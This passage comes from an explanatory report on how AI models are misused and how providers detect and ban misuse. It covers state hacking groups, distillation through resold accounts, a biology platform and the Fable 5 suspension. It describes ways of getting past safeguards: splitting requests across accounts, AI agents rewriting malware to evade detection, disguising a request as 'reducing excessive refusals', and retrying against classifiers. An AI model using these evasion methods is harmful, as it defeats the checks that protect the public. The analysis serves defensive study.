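Even without such a revealing document, many slightly suspicious requests can add up to strong evidence. In an invented example, one buyer in 100,000 is evading sanctions, and each request in a certain style is 1.2 times as likely to come from an evader as from an honest buyer. If the requests are independent, the odds after *n* of them are

odds = (1/99,999) × 1.2ⁿ

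| Requests examined together | Chance that the buyer is an evader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% |
| 20 | 0.04% |
| 40 | 1.4% |
| 60 | 36% |

One request reveals almost nothing, but sixty justify human review. The evidence grows more slowly than in the table because real requests are not independent. An honest buyer with one unusual project may send many similar requests.

The calculation also depends on the provider knowing that all sixty requests came from the same buyer. If the buyer spreads them evenly over 15 accounts and the provider examines each account separately, it sees only four requests at a time, and the chance for each account is about 0.002 per cent. The provider therefore has to link accounts as well as analyse their contents.

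Splitting up the work also makes it harder for the model itself to refuse. An Iranian group that Anthropic calls GTG-30006 used free accounts across 16 single-user organisations to build software for spying on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the group broke the work into smaller pieces across later sessions.

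### What an operation can do before a ban

Each day before an operation is detected can matter. Anthropic's clearest example is GTG-20006, a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. The group used AI to automate most of its work, from sending deceptive e-mails to copying stolen files. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

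Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Before Anthropic stopped it, the group had:

- taken e-mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office
- stolen a software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built
- copied more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of over half a million companies from a North African government authority

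The list shows that Anthropic's monitoring caught this operation too late for these victims. Nobody outside the company can judge how quickly the monitoring worked, because Anthropic does not say when the operation began or when it banned the accounts.

Other attacks were so fast that even a prompt investigation would have come too late. The investigation of GTG-1002 took ten days, but criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, extracted over 2,100 sets of login tokens from the systems of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another case, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

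Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block activity such as ransomware development in real time. But a single request gives far less evidence of a user's purpose than weeks of activity do, and by the time software has compared those weeks, an attacker may have finished. Providers need both kinds of check, though a careful attacker can still get past the real-time check and act before the slower one detects the misuse.

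A ban can also leave people with what the model helped them make. One group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it has evidence that the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

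Providers have more time to catch influence operations, because propaganda does little harm until people read it. Anthropic banned a French advertising company's account that had produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites. The articles had attracted little visible interest. Anthropic says it stopped the operation before it found a real audience, but also that such operations often fail to find one, so the ban may have made little difference.

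### A plan that went ahead after ChatGPT refused

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which included negative comments from fake accounts and complaints from people posing as foreign residents.

At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI searched the internet for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found it on several platforms, along with hostile cartoons of Takaichi that did not seem to come from OpenAI's models. The most popular cartoon it found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four.

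OpenAI learned of the campaign because the user came back for help with the wording of a report. Otherwise, its records would have shown only a successful refusal.

The user's other reports described a much larger programme of "cyber special operations", with 300 operators in one province and thousands of fake accounts. They also mentioned trials of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm which models the operators used. If the claim about the trials is true, perhaps no provider has logs of that work, and OpenAI saw little beyond the user's reports.

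When an operation uses several closed models, each provider sees only part of the evidence. The Chinese dating studio used Claude for conversation, another company's small model to suggest replies for its paid workers, and a third model to edit pictures. The image model's provider might have seen only requests for attractive portraits. Anthropic passed its findings on to the companies concerned, but this kind of sharing helps only after one company has recognised the fraud.

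A provider also can't measure the effects of a text from its own logs. A user connected to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts for X from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and was posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and was posted by an account with 827 followers. OpenAI could see this difference in followers only on X.

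### What the study of 832 banned accounts found

Case studies don't show how common each kind of misuse is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) took a broader view by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

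Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three elements: how threatening the user was, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added the elements because multiplying them would give a score of zero to somebody who had built working malware but had not yet attacked anyone.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About two thirds (560) used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a victim's network). Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to risk. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Technical skill was also a weak predictor. Its correlation with the rest of the score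 was 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation.

The finding about lateral movement partly results from the method, since the scoring gives such techniques more weight. The weak correlation with skill is more informative, because Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before calculating it and so were not comparing skill with itself.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5 per cent in the first half of the year to 56.1 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

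### Why banned accounts are a biased sample

The study includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose accounts contained enough detail to classify. Suppose 1,000 careful and 1,000 careless hackers use a service, and the provider catches 10 per cent of the careful ones and 60 per cent of the careless ones. It will ban 100 careful and 600 careless hackers. Someone who studied only the banned accounts would conclude that one hacker in seven is careful, when the true share is half.

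The same reasoning gives a way to test the trend. The odds that a banned account is high-risk depend on two things, the odds among all malicious users and how much more easily the provider catches the high-risk ones:

observed odds = true odds × (detection rate for high-risk users / detection rate for low-risk users)

If "high-risk" means a score of medium or above, the observed odds of a user being high-risk rose by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.50 (33.5/66.5) to 1.28 (56.1/43.9). Better detection could explain all of this increase only if Anthropic became 2.5 times better at catching high-risk users relative to low-risk ones within about six months. That is possible, since the company improved its cyber classifiers after GTG-1002, but it would be a large change, so some of the increase is probably real. Guru and colleagues also saw more users asking for help with work inside networks they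 had already entered, which fits a real change, although improved classifiers might find more of those users too.

The most capable attackers may be missing from the cases that providers detect. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for Chinese state hackers to use Claude, where they were likely to be caught, when they could have built their own tool. She suspected that the group, GTG-1002, wanted publicity, though it may have wanted the better model. A group that values secrecy above all has good reason to avoid closed models, and if it does, it won't appear in a provider's statistics.

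To estimate how much misuse it misses, a provider could have reviewers examine a random sample of accounts that its software has not flagged. If they found no malicious accounts among 10,000, the 3/*n* rule implies there could still be as many as 30,000 on a service with 100 million. The provider could also hire people to run realistic fake operations and count how many its staff discover. Anthropic and OpenAI published no such detection rates with these cases.

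They also gave no figures for false positives, such as the number of honest security testers whose accounts they investigated or banned. Anthropic has tried to reduce such mistakes through a verification programme that lets defenders keep using Claude for work that attackers also do. GTG-1002's members posed as defenders, so the programme's value depends on how well Anthropic checks who its customers are.

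## Stolen and resold accounts that hide who is using a model

Reseller networks open or steal accounts with a provider and sell access through them. The provider sees the reseller's accounts, and the reseller may be the only one who knows who wrote a request. This makes it harder for the provider to link requests from the same person. Anthropic and US agencies call such services "transfer stations".

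### How resellers get round bans and limits

Suppose a reseller has 100 accounts and 2,000 customers, and its software sends each request through whichever account has capacity. One customer's work is then scattered over many accounts, and each account mixes the work of many strangers. This weakens several of the provider's controls:

- A ban closes one account, but the customer's next request goes through another.
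- A regional limit depends on where a request seems to come from. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but a reseller can relay requests from there through a permitted country.
- A limit on each account's requests only determines how many accounts the reseller needs.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed requests from companies copying Claude with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

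Bans can still work if they come quickly. If a reseller opens 500 accounts a day and each survives for a week, it has about 3,500 working accounts at any time. If the provider bans each account after one day instead, the reseller has only about 500. The provider bans 500 accounts a day in both cases, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how well they work.

### The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba

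The largest case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is a distillation campaign by people Anthropic links to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. The campaign's main purpose was to collect Claude's written reasoning to train Qwen. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

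That is about 860 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Someone who types a message every two minutes for eight hours sends only 240. But a programmer's coding agent may call the model every ten seconds, reaching 860 calls in less than two and a half hours. The average is heavy use, but some honest customers would exceed it. A limit of 500 a day would interrupt those customers, while the reseller could maintain its traffic by using 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500.

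In other campaigns the average was much lower. The last column below is calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 26 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 6 |

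These averages assume that every account was active throughout. If Anthropic banned many of them early, the accounts were busier while active than the averages suggest, and some may also have carried other traffic. Even so, no reasonable limit would catch an account that makes six requests a day. Similarity between requests is a better clue. In February, Anthropic described variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

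Alibaba's traffic came through two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account did not reliably identify the company behind a request.

The second row comes from a letter that Anthropic sent to US senators in June, and Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* gives its dates. If the letter's count included all of Alibaba's traffic up to 5 June, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the following eight weeks, an average of about 2.2 million a day. In that case, daily traffic more than tripled while Anthropic was trying to stop the campaign. Anthropic may instead have found earlier traffic it had missed in June.

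### Kimi and DeepSeek users who were talking to Claude

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly used accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic attributes over 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot.

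DeepSeek allegedly did the same to some customers who used its models through coding tools such as Claude Code. Anthropic attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, but does not say how many were relayed customer requests.

If Anthropic is right, these customers thought they were dealing with a Chinese company and could not have known that an American one received their data and could read their requests. One customer, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras to check whether one person was behaving abnormally. Another, working with data from a Russian defence agency, exposed working passwords for a government database. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said in NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* that if a US company secretly rerouted its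 users' requests like this, it would be "a large privacy scandal".

A company can also obtain Claude's replies without opening any accounts. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors that got them from intermediaries who logged their users' conversations. Banning SenseTime's accounts would not stop it from buying transcripts, because the requests came from other people, who may have had ordinary reasons for using Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own reselling service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

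### How strong the evidence is

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts. In September it accused seven companies, and its counts for five of them total about 190 million exchanges. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million. Anthropic didn't state what period the February counts cover, and it improved its detection between February and September, so the increase doesn't reliably measure growth.

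In February, Anthropic identified the companies through network addresses, information attached to requests and, in some cases, other firms that had seen the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched some of Moonshot's request data to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details are more persuasive than a location or a writing style, but outsiders can't check them without Anthropic's records.

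The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had no comment in June (Eastland, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*). In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely used technique and said the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. Tian is right that distillation is common, and Klein says Anthropic has improved its own models with it, but that does not answer the allegation about thousands of false accounts.

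Anthropic has its own interests here. It competes with these companies, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and used the June letter to ask Congress for tighter limits on chip exports. Other American sources make similar claims. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

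In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese companies. The advisory is the best outside support for Anthropic's account, although the agencies may have relied partly on data from the American companies. But it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. Its list for Moonshot also includes a version of gpt-oss, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have downloaded. These errors or loose descriptions don't refute the main claim, but they are a reason to be cautious about the details.

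Chinese companies likely collected Claude's replies on a large scale through false accounts. The exact totals, and how much the replies improved each company's models, are much less certain.

### Attacks on someone else's account

Criminals can also use a real customer's account by stealing its API key, a secret string of characters that the provider uses to identify which customer is making a request. Companies sometimes leave their keys in published code or apps by mistake, and thieves search for them. A thief can sell a stolen key or use the model at the owner's expense, and any attack made with the key looks like the owner's work.

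Hackers linked to ShinyHunters, the group that stole login tokens from dozens of companies, used one stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity service and continue attacks on a non-profit organisation. Another hacker, who targeted European political parties and media, used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' requests. This hacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

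Identity checks at sign-up do not prevent the use of stolen keys, because the customer who opened the account is genuine. Banning the account stops the thief from using the key, but it also cuts off the victim and may interrupt their business. The provider could instead ask the victim to replace the key. This is less disruptive but slower, and it fails if the thief still has access to the victim's systems and can take the new key.

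Buyers of resold access may become victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but passed its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

### A biology platform that returned within days

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked every exchange in which a user sought help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, so that it spread more easily and evaded the immune system. This kind of work, called gain-of-function research, can help biologists develop vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. Anthropic investigated further because the work would take place at a military research institute, although the application suggested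 that the researchers were civilians.

Anthropic found that the request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company does not offer Claude. The platform relayed their traffic through the United States and hid the content of that traffic by using a service with zero data retention. But the platform's developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and false accounts. This probably explains how Anthropic learned so much about them, including that they sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

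Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform, and its users still reached Claude through partners with zero data retention.

The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator described the task as reducing excessive refusals. Many honest developers have that problem, so Claude had little reason to refuse. Meanwhile, the chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the written results.

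Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Klein said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The case shows that a platform Anthropic had identified, investigated and banned could continue with little interruption, but it does not establish that a weapons programme evaded the ban.

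### What the biology classifiers let through

The classifiers did stop the most dangerous requests on Anthropic's better-protected models, which reduced the help another researcher received but did not end the work. This researcher was planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, all on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two weaker models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a more capable model could have given.

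Other requests passed the classifiers because the same knowledge can serve both medicine and weapons. A scientist at a state-associated laboratory used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The scientist proposed to find and delete a gene that helps such a virus evade the immune system, which would weaken the virus. The classifiers allowed the work because this was its stated aim, but the same finding could help someone preserve or strengthen the gene's function.

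The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic could read the application but could not rely on the account's other messages to learn about the application's author, because other customers had written most of them.

Two more researchers studied venoms and toxins that might yield painkillers or new poisons. Anthropic's classifier blocked little of their work, and the company says it intended this. It built the classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these were trained scientists working on new compounds. A stricter classifier would also have blocked much research into new medicines.

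Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it did not have to prove bad intent. Although this makes the bans easier to justify under the company's rules, it makes them harder to defend as a measure against weapons, because scientists in supported regions could presumably do the same work, while those with harmless projects in unsupported regions can't use Claude at all. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

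### Countermeasures and their costs to honest users

Since the content of a request may reveal little, providers also look at how people use their accounts. The US agencies' warning signs include nonstop use around the clock, new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Providers can check for these signs without reading conversations. But an honest start-up that runs coding agents overnight may show all three signs, while a reseller may avoid them by spreading its traffic across many accounts.

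Anthropic tries to link suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against all of them together. This makes it harder for the organisation to move from one account to the next, but linking the accounts takes time, and they may stay open while investigators gather evidence. A mistake also does more damage, because the provider may cut off an entire company instead of one person.

Identity checks make each new account harder to obtain. Anthropic requires them when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened verification for its student, security researcher and start-up programmes, because fraudsters often exploited them. Honest applicants therefore face more checks, must trust another company with their documents, and may lose access if they lack suitable ones. Criminals can get round some checks. One group tricked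 people into completing genuine identity checks on fake websites, then took over the verified sessions.

The US agencies also suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered or less detailed answers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This makes the collected replies less useful for training, but it can also harm honest customers who are wrongly flagged. Suppose that 5,000 of a service's 2 million accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4,000 distillers and almost 10,000 honest customers, who would get worse answers and not know why. The distillers are more likely to notice, since the agencies report that they already test replies for such countermeasures. A provider should reserve secret changes for confirmed cases. An open block is fairer to suspects because they know about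 it and can complain.

Some protections apply to every customer. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied replies less useful for training but also gives honest customers less information about why Claude made a mistake.

For advanced biology, Anthropic concludes that the most capable models are safe to offer only through programmes for vetted users. Someone who knows the applicant's institution and project can judge a request about a toxin much better than a classifier can. Vetting suits this field because relatively few people need such help. But it favours well-known laboratories over independent or poorly funded scientists, and it gives a private company influence over who can do research. Belonging to a respectable institution also doesn't guarantee that a user is safe, as the chikungunya case suggests. Criminals have tried to get access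 to restricted models through such programmes and through companies that test models for providers.

Providers can share information to deal with users who move from one model to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share information about distillation, and the US agencies want cloud companies and resellers of model access to join in. Warnings can help a company recognise a group that has just lost its accounts elsewhere. They can also spread a mistake, so that a wrongly accused customer loses access to every major model at once. A company that receives a warning should therefore investigate before banning anyone.

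### What one provider's ban achieves

A ban hurts a user only to the extent that the next best model is worse or costs more. Zhipu, the Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, first tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic's safeguards made this difficult, Zhipu's staff continued the campaign by switching to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

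Even if every closed provider banned a user, that user could still run open-weight models. If the best open model is *m* months behind the best closed one, a perfect joint ban keeps today's best capabilities from the user for about *m* months. With a lag of twelve months, a virologist banned in May 2026 could still have used a model about as capable as Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025 and which gave the bird flu researcher mostly clerical help. With a lag of three months, the virologist could have used a model close to the best closed model of February 2026, possibly without any safeguards.

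The lag also differs between skills. An open model might write code almost as well as the best closed model but be much worse at planning experiments, so an average score on general benchmarks could mislead a provider about the lag in biology. Distillation can shorten the lag, particularly if companies that copy closed models publish the weights of their own. Anthropic's research suggests that copied reasoning can improve a model's biology and cyber skills even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

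A ban by Anthropic alone achieved much less than this limit against the biology platform, because the operator already had another company's model as a substitute and soon regained access to Claude. The ban and the takedown of the relays probably delayed the operator and cost it some money. If Anthropic had kept the platform off Claude, the researchers would have lost whatever advantage Claude had over the permissive models. Anthropic did not publish a comparison, so outsiders can't tell how large that advantage was.

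## How stored conversations and a forced shutdown tested control over Claude Fable 5

The operator of the biology platform hid its users' requests by using a service with zero data retention. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two models for which it no longer offered zero-data-retention agreements. Three days later the US government restricted who could use them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

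Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled people. Because Fable 5's underlying model has the same abilities, its safeguards had to stop the public from using them.

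### Why Anthropic wanted to store every conversation

Anthropic required all prompts and replies for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The rule overrode earlier zero data retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. It didn't affect consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats. Business customers could keep zero data retention for older models and set up a separate workspace for the new ones.

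Anthropic explained in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Spies or extortionists might run a long campaign in which each step looks harmless.

The argument for storing conversations is stronger for campaigns than for repeated attempts. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results even under zero data retention, so it could count several hundred blocked requests from one customer without storing their text. The requests in a well-disguised campaign may never set off a classifier, in which case only their text can connect them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes one such case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against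 about 50 organisations, an AI agent gave parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic has not argued that 30 days is the right period. A shorter period lets an attacker hide more by working slowly. In the earlier invented example of a buyer evading sanctions, 60 slightly suspicious requests raised the chance of guilt to 36 per cent. If the buyer sends one such request a day, a 30-day store holds only 30 of them, and the chance is about 0.24 per cent. A 60-day store would be enough to catch this buyer, but it would also hold twice as much of everyone else's text. Working slowly also limits what attackers can do. The criminals who took login tokens from more than 40 companies in 34 hours could not have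 done so at one request a day.

Anthropic promised not to train on the stored conversations, and by default none of its staff could read them. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations through a controlled process, for example after software had flagged them. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted conversations after 30 days unless software had flagged them or the law required longer storage.

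At launch Anthropic also placed undisclosed limits on the use of Fable 5 for AI research, but withdrew them after protests. Customers can't appeal a limit they don't know about. Anthropic is more open about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, since it tells users when it has blocked a request and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

### What business customers objected to

Many businesses accepted that storing conversations helped to detect attacks but still could not use the models. A bank or hospital that lets another company hold its data may have to notify its own customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. According to Help Net Security, these customers did not object to review itself, but to Anthropic's staff doing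 it. Their own staff already had the training and clearance to read such records, and Anthropic's did not.

In a risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could seriously harm its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it. It kept the rule anyway because it considered storage essential to detecting sophisticated attacks, according to Axios. Companies rarely publish such warnings about their own policies, so the warning makes it more credible that Anthropic's motive was security. The admission doesn't show that the rule worked, and Anthropic has not said whether the extra records from former ZDR customers exposed any attack.

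### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Customers had three days to consider the new terms before they lost access to the model. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Testing had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic warned at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

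Then the US government learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells Claude through its cloud. The researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

On Friday 12 June, the government applied export controls to both models, effective immediately. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, to whom the order did not apply.

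The data that providers normally collect could not have solved this problem. A phone number or payment card may indicate where someone lives, but not their citizenship. A Canadian student in Ohio can have the same kind of card and the same internet connection as her American roommate. Checking the users of business customers' products would have been even harder. Anthropic doesn't know who those people are, so it would have needed each company to check its own customers' passports.

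Checking a small number of organisations was more practical. On 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after the order. Access through the cloud companies was to follow as soon as possible.

The suspension showed how much control closed access gives a provider, since Anthropic could cut off every user at once. But the government wanted a much narrower restriction, which Anthropic could not apply because it did not know enough about its users.

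### How dangerous the bypass was

Anthropic, the company that the order restricted, gives only a brief account of the government's reasons. It says the Amazon report prompted the order. The use of export controls suggests that officials were mainly worried about foreign users, because such controls limit who may receive a technology.

Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly on what they knew. The model underneath Fable 5 was exceptionally good at hacking, and researchers had got past some of its safeguards within days of release. A bypass that reveals a few flaws might also work for something worse, and nobody could rule that out on the first day. Officials could also lift a suspension after two weeks, but they couldn't undo a successful attack on a hospital or power company.

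Anthropic argued that the bypass had revealed nothing special. It tested less capable models and found that several, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it listed for the exploit demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic described the work as routine defensive security that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution.

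If those tests were fair, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could get the same help from a Chinese company. Other researchers could check the results if they had the Amazon report. But Anthropic doesn't say how it prompted the other models, and a model that has been told where to look has an easier task than one that has to search. The comparison also covers only the flaws in the report, so it doesn't show whether the same technique would have failed on harder problems. Anthropic, Amazon and the government did investigate for about two weeks, though, and Anthropic says they found no sign of greater abilities.

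On this evidence, a short suspension was defensible and a long one would not have been. The difficulty was that nobody had agreed in advance how to judge the seriousness of a bypass. Anthropic has since begun to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

- How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
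- How much skill and effort does it take to turn the bypass into an attack?
- How easily can other people find out about it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the question about existing tools. That score would depend on other companies' products, because the same bypass becomes less serious whenever a competitor releases a stronger model with weaker safeguards. The scale could still help a government decide whether to restrict a model, order a repair or do nothing. It matters a great deal who assigns the scores, because a provider has good reason to rate its own bypasses as minor.

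### The repaired classifier and its safety margin

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks it in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one known technique and not to attacks in general. A 99 per cent block rate also offers less protection against somebody who keeps trying. If every attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

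1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success would be about 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 300. Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier may block every version of a request for the same reason. Someone who succeeds on the hundredth attempt also leaves evidence of 99 blocked requests. The classifier therefore works much better if the provider also looks for repeated failures and stops the user before an attempt succeeds.

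The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not published how many more. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards passed a request to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Even before the new classifier, a rate of 5 per cent would have meant one interruption a week for a programmer with 20 weekly sessions.

Anthropic accepts many such mistakes on purpose. Its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defence, and some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

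A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a provider receives a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and the provider widens the margin by lowering the score at which it blocks requests.

| Safety margin | Share of harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Share of harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
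|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100 | 1% | 9,990 |
| Moderate | 97% | 30 | 4% | 39,960 |
| Wide | 99.5% | 5 | 15% | 149,850 |

A moderate margin stops 70 more harmful requests and blocks about 30,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 430 for each harmful request stopped. Moving from a moderate to a wide margin stops only 25 more harmful requests and blocks another 110,000 harmless ones, or about 4,400 for each harmful request stopped. The last few harmful requests look so much like harmless ones that a provider can catch them only by blocking many harmless requests too. To reduce both errors at once, a provider needs a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

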